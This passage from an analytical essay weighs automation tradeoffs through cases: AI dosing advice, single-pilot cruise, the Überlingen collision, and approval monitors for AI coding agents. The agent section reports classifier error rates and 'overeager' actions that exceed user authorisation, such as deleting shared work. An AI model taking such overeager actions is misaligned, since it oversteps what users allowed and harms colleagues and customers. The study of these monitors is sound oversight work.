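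But a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual one, so those comparisons change two things. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Americans scored a doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose given, whether it was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added 0.29 points. The AI's recommendation therefore raised scores slightly more than following normal practice did. The German public gave the AI's recommendation less weight. It added 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one.

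These experiments are a fairly good guide to first reactions, but real jurors hear from witnesses and argue with each other. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants for reasons set in advance, such as failing attention checks. All the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so even the doctors who rejected standard advice did not look clearly unreasonable. If the pattern holds in court, people whose job is to check a machine will be legally safer when they agree with it. A hospital that automates only up to level 4 to keep a doctor's independent judgment may therefore get less of that judgment than it expects.

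### Whether liability changes designs

None of these studies measured what designers do. The best evidence on behaviour comes from small aircraft. In 1994 the US Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that accidents then became about 14 percent less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This supports the view that liability affects precautions, and it is a reason not to place all of it on the manufacturer. But those aircraft had already been built, so the change in the law could not have affected their design.

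Researchers could fairly easily test how liability affects designers' choices. They could give alarm engineers the same detector and the same data on how people respond, then randomly assign each engineer one of two liability rules. Some would pay only for hazards the alarm missed, while others would pay a fixed share of the harm from every accident. If liability causes excessive warnings, engineers under the first rule should choose a more sensitive setting. The same method could test whether designers choose level 4 over level 6 when the law blames the controller for any decision the controller approves.

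Researchers could study the new laws' effects on real products by recording how cars, medical software and industrial systems work before and after the European directive applies, and comparing them with versions sold in countries whose laws have not changed. They would look for changes in alarm settings, in limits on where the automation works, and in how much the operator has to approve. Manufacturers often sell the same hardware everywhere, so differences are most likely to appear in software that can vary by country. The AI Act's oversight duties start only a year or two after the directive, so researchers would need to collect the first data soon to be able to tell which law caused a change.

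Even a clear change in design would not show that the law had made people safer, because a manufacturer might respond to greater liability either by fixing a dangerous fault or by adding a button for the operator to press before every action. Researchers would also need accident rates and some measure of whether operators catch the machine's errors. Company documents could help explain why a design changed, but they usually become public only when a case goes to trial, and confidential settlements like Tesla's keep most of them private.

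## Who should set the balance between efficiency and safety?

Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given saving, whether or not liability changes how systems are designed. One proposal is to let companies make that decision and automate whatever lowers their costs.

### The case for automating whatever lowers cost

Passengers benefit from savings and extra capacity. If a conflict tool lets a sector handle seven more aircraft, roughly a thousand passengers arrive sooner. An airline that burns less fuel can charge less, and its competitors will often force it to.

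Cheaper air travel can save lives. Suppose lower fares lead people to fly a million 300-mile trips that they would otherwise have driven. American driving has roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so this would avoid about three fatal crashes. Flying also carries some risk, but much less per mile. A regulator who blocked the cost saving would not know which road deaths resulted from that decision.

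Companies also pay for many of their own mistakes. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft and many customers, so its estimate of what automation costs already includes some of the harm a crash does. It also knows its own operations better than any committee does.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that designers who automate each subsystem because it pays for itself leave the operator with whatever was too difficult or expensive to automate. Those tasks may not fit together into a job that anyone can do well.

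For example, suppose a control centre buys four systems from four suppliers. Each saves $1 million a year, and each supplier assumes that a controller can take over within 30 seconds if its system fails. Each business case may be correct on its own. But if one fault stops all four systems, a single controller who takes them over one at a time needs two minutes to take over all four. No supplier has counted that delay, because it arises only when several systems fail together.

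A defender of the economic case can accept this and say that companies should automate whatever lowers the cost of the whole operation. This is a good revision of the argument, but it works only if somebody is responsible for the whole operation and loses money when it fails. In the three decisions below, the people who could save money or effort were mostly not the only ones at risk.

### One pilot at the controls during cruise

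Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting, and the aim is to need fewer of these extra pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cited potential gains in safety and efficiency and the industry's needs as reasons for studying smaller crews.

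It commissioned researchers to find out whether such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments, in which one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes.

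Workload was manageable while nothing went wrong. In one experiment, pilots flying alone rated it as a comfortable, busy pace or lower, and reported being bored. In the other experiment, workload could become high when a complex system failed, although crews varied a lot. One pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot had returned.

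Fatigue was a bigger problem. In the experiment that examined it, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. It is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone, because the project's review of earlier research found no good evidence on that question.

A pilot flying alone may also fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacitation. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but even if they always recognised the problem, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

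The resting pilot can't take over immediately either, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the pilot flying must stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, less than the 150 minutes in the experiments.

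This evidence does not prove that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well several systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because manufacturers gave them no details. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, though few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started. European rules already allow one pilot to sleep at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, so the proposal would make an existing risk last longer.

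The benefit is even less certain than the risk. Rutten and colleagues found that most categories of airline cost would stay the same, while new equipment, procedures and training would cost money. They expected no savings from longer duty periods because they assumed the limits on pilots' working hours would not change. But much of the reason for the proposal is that the rest periods could let airlines fly longer routes with two pilots. An estimate of the savings under different limits would have shown what Europe gives up by refusing the proposal.

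Airlines and manufacturers stood to gain, and passengers might have gained through lower fares, but passengers and pilots would have borne the risk. The stated criterion was equivalent safety, which gives savings no weight until a design is as safe as the present one. Nobody stated how the decision should weigh the lone pilot's boredom and discomfort, or the loss of other pilots' jobs.

In June 2025 EASA wanted more research and new technology before recommending single-pilot operations, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the cockpit technology the agency wanted first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic safety backups. According to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*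 (2025), the pause was temporary and Airbus would probably continue development. Pilots' representatives welcomed the findings and warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience", as Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports. These representatives also have a commercial interest in keeping two pilots, but they could still be right about fatigue.

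### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so if one tells its pilots to climb, the other tells its pilots to descend.

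Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each crew had two possible sources of instructions, and the danger came from the combination.

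| | Boeing crew follows the controller | Boeing crew follows TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev crew follows the controller** | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level | Both descend |
| **Tupolev crew follows TCAS** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing stays level | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends |

The crews had learned different priorities. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, says the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* adds that the TCAS manufacturer called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that clearly told pilots to follow TCAS. BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

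Each airline had weighed the controller's judgment against the machine's output, but neither could keep its own passengers safe by doing so alone. The TCAS units showed no sign of a malfunction, so a designer who compared only their failure rate with that of controllers would have missed the failure of integration.

The controller had the kind of leftover job that Parasuraman and colleagues had warned about. He was working alone at two adjacent workstations with different radio frequencies, and was busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work on the radar system had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also down, and the backup line had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to warn him.

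By the time the controller noticed the conflict himself, it was too late to keep the aircraft properly apart. He ordered a descent of 1,000 feet, which takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, the normal rate for a TCAS descent. After seven seconds, the aircraft were already closer than the required seven nautical miles.

A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest. Managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it when traffic was light. It gave controllers a break and let the company cover the night with two people, but the passengers who bore the added risk knew nothing about it. The company had adopted a new safety policy the previous October, yet BFU found that nobody had assessed the risks of the night shift or of that night's maintenance. Although the company said safety was its priority, it also gave some weight to rest and economy when staffing the shift,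 and nobody had to say how much.

In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, strengthened its rules on following TCAS and never manoeuvring against it, effective 27 November 2003. BFU also told the Swiss authorities to keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, make sure controllers know when the conflict warning is unavailable, and have calls switch automatically to the backup telephone system.

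New TCAS software, version 7.1, followed in June 2008. The FAA explains that it can reverse its instructions in more cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together. It also replaced an instruction to adjust vertical speed, which pilots sometimes followed in the wrong direction, with "Level off".

The 2003 rule change shows that a system's level of automation may be a poor guide to who is in charge. Both before and after the change, TCAS proposed one manoeuvre and the pilot flew it, which is level 4 on the ten-point scale. Pilots lost most of their freedom to refuse, even though the equipment could have stayed the same. Some newer aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, and Rutten and colleagues assumed that any airliner with a single pilot in cruise would do so.

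### How often an AI agent should ask for approval

A coding agent that asks permission before every command gives its user many chances to stop a mistake, but it also interrupts the user constantly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

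Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual commands, which suggests that they pay more attention when a request involves a real choice. Some will have rejected a plan simply because they preferred another, and the high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Many users also stop reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Citing an earlier Anthropic study, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

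Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier, a model that decides whether each risky-looking action may go ahead. A quick filter checks the action first, and a slower check then reviews anything the filter would block. In March, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two together.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions wrongly allowed |
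|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. By adding the slower check, Anthropic accepted more of these in return for far fewer needless interruptions. The method that Sheridan and Parasuraman used to compare human and machine detectors gives the price. If $p$ is the share of actions that are overeager, adding the check is worthwhile when

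$$\frac{\text{harm from one miss}}{\text{cost of one wrong block}} < \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{0.085-0.004}{0.17-0.066}.$$

If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the right-hand side is about 780. A wrong block usually only forces a retry. If a retry takes ten seconds, Anthropic's choice makes sense as long as the average miss does less harm than about two hours of delay. If only one action in 10,000 is overeager, the limit rises to about 22 hours. Anthropic published neither the share of overeager actions nor the average harm of a miss, so a user can't tell which limit applies or whether the choice meets it. The 17 percent also comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

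Whether 17 percent is good depends on how many mistakes people would catch. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was much safer than having no checks but arguably worse than careful manual approval. It then tested how careful people are by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in which one request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

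The classifier caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command as a second check. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. An engineer about to change a live database would probably read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes.

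Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a restricted area of the computer and asks for approval to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent can now answer these requests instead of the user. If it refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI reports that in a sample of its own use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests, and 99.93 percent of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8 percent of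 actions needed a request. OpenAI also says that sessions stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. This measures the drop in interruptions very well, but the approval rate can't show whether the reviewer refused the right 0.9 percent of requests.

Users get most of the time savings, and developers get a product that people use more. Users bear some of the risk, but so do colleagues whose files an agent might delete and customers whose records are in the database. Anthropic stated its error rates and its aim of interrupting people less, but did not state explicitly how much harm to colleagues or customers would justify an interruption.

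Anthropic lets others adjust the balance. It wrote the general rules for judging an action, but users can specify which systems to trust and what to block or allow, and administrators can set a default for a whole organisation. Most people probably keep the settings they are given, so Anthropic's defaults matter more than this division of control suggests.

### Who should supply the weights

Designers know best what each improvement would cost, and they can make improvements while they are still cheap. They may also be the only people with enough data. For example, no single user of Claude Code could have discovered that people approve 97 percent of requests. But designers profit from selling the system and can choose what to disclose. The manufacturers who wanted single-pilot cruise did not give researchers the details they needed to assess it.

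Operators know how the work is done in practice. Several pilots told Rutten and colleagues that a fixed recovery period after waking was unrealistic, because a captain who wakes up in an emergency will not wait. A designer working from the written procedure would have missed this. But operators see few serious failures, so a risky habit can feel safe for years. The Zurich controllers rested at night and many developers turn off approvals, and both arrangements were convenient for the people who were supposed to provide the protection. Their employers may have encouraged it, which is another reason not to treat an operator's consent as sufficient.

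Regulators can make everyone follow the same rule, which neither group can do. This was essential for TCAS, because even if an airline chose the best possible rule, its planes could still collide with those of an airline that chose a different one. Regulators can also protect a careful company from losing business to a careless one. One weakness is that they can be slow. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The stronger international rules took effect almost three years later. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because they get blamed for crashes but rarely for missed benefits.

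The people exposed to the risk have the best moral claim to set the balance, since they stand to lose their lives or property. Passengers, for example, can also weigh both sides because they want cheap fares as well as safe flights. A regulator could give a representative group of passengers the range of outcomes and ask them for swing weights. But most people have never thought about how many minutes of delay they would accept to make a rare failure rarer, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded. It may also be impossible to know in advance whose data an AI agent will damage. Some people at risk, such as those living under a flight path, get none of the savings.

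No group is a good source for everything, but each can answer part of the question. Designers and operators can supply most of the facts about cost and performance. People who would be harmed, or someone who represents them, should decide how much avoiding that harm is worth. A developer can reasonably choose to work without approvals when risking only their own files, but should not be able to make that choice for a hospital's patient records. When one party's choice changes what is safe for another, as it did with TCAS, a regulator should set a common rule.

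This division would still leave disputes. EASA represents passengers when it demands equivalent safety, but passengers might accept a very small added risk for a large enough saving. Nobody can tell whether they would without estimates of the risk and the saving. For now the agency's demand is easy to defend, because the researchers found little expected saving and several unsolved problems. It would be harder to defend if the manufacturers showed that the added risk was tiny and that fares would fall by a tenth.

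### What to publish

A record of the weights should be detailed enough for an outsider to recalculate the decision and disagree with a particular number. The table lists what the record should contain, with examples from the decisions about cruise flight and AI agents.

| What to record | One pilot during cruise | Approval of an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| The options, including no change | Two pilots throughout, or one resting for up to 150 minutes | Manual approval, automatic review or no checks |
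| The range of results on each criterion | Time to detect incapacitation, fatigue, savings per flight | Wrong blocks, missed dangerous actions, time saved |
| Limits that no benefit can override | Safety equal to that of two pilots | Kinds of action that always need a person |
| The exchange rate between criteria | Savings needed to justify a given added risk, if any | Wrong blocks worth accepting to prevent one miss |
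| Who gains and who bears the risk | Airlines and perhaps passengers; passengers and crew | Users and developers; users, colleagues and customers |
| Who chose the weights, and their interests | The regulator, after hearing manufacturers and unions | The developer, then administrators and users |
| Evidence that is missing or withheld | How well the replacement systems work | How common and how harmful dangerous actions are |
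| What would reopen the decision | A proven system for detecting incapacitation | A new model, or a rise in serious misses |

The record should also show whether other plausible weights would change the choice, and include objections from anyone who wanted different weights. For the approval classifier, a user would learn far more from a range of two to 22 hours of delay per miss than from a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

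Companies will be reluctant to publish how much they would spend to prevent a death. A manufacturer that records a figure can expect a lawyer to read it to a jury, while a competitor that never recorded one looks more humane. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same record from every company that sells a comparable system. Regulators would also have to publish their own figures, including the value they place on savings they refuse to allow.
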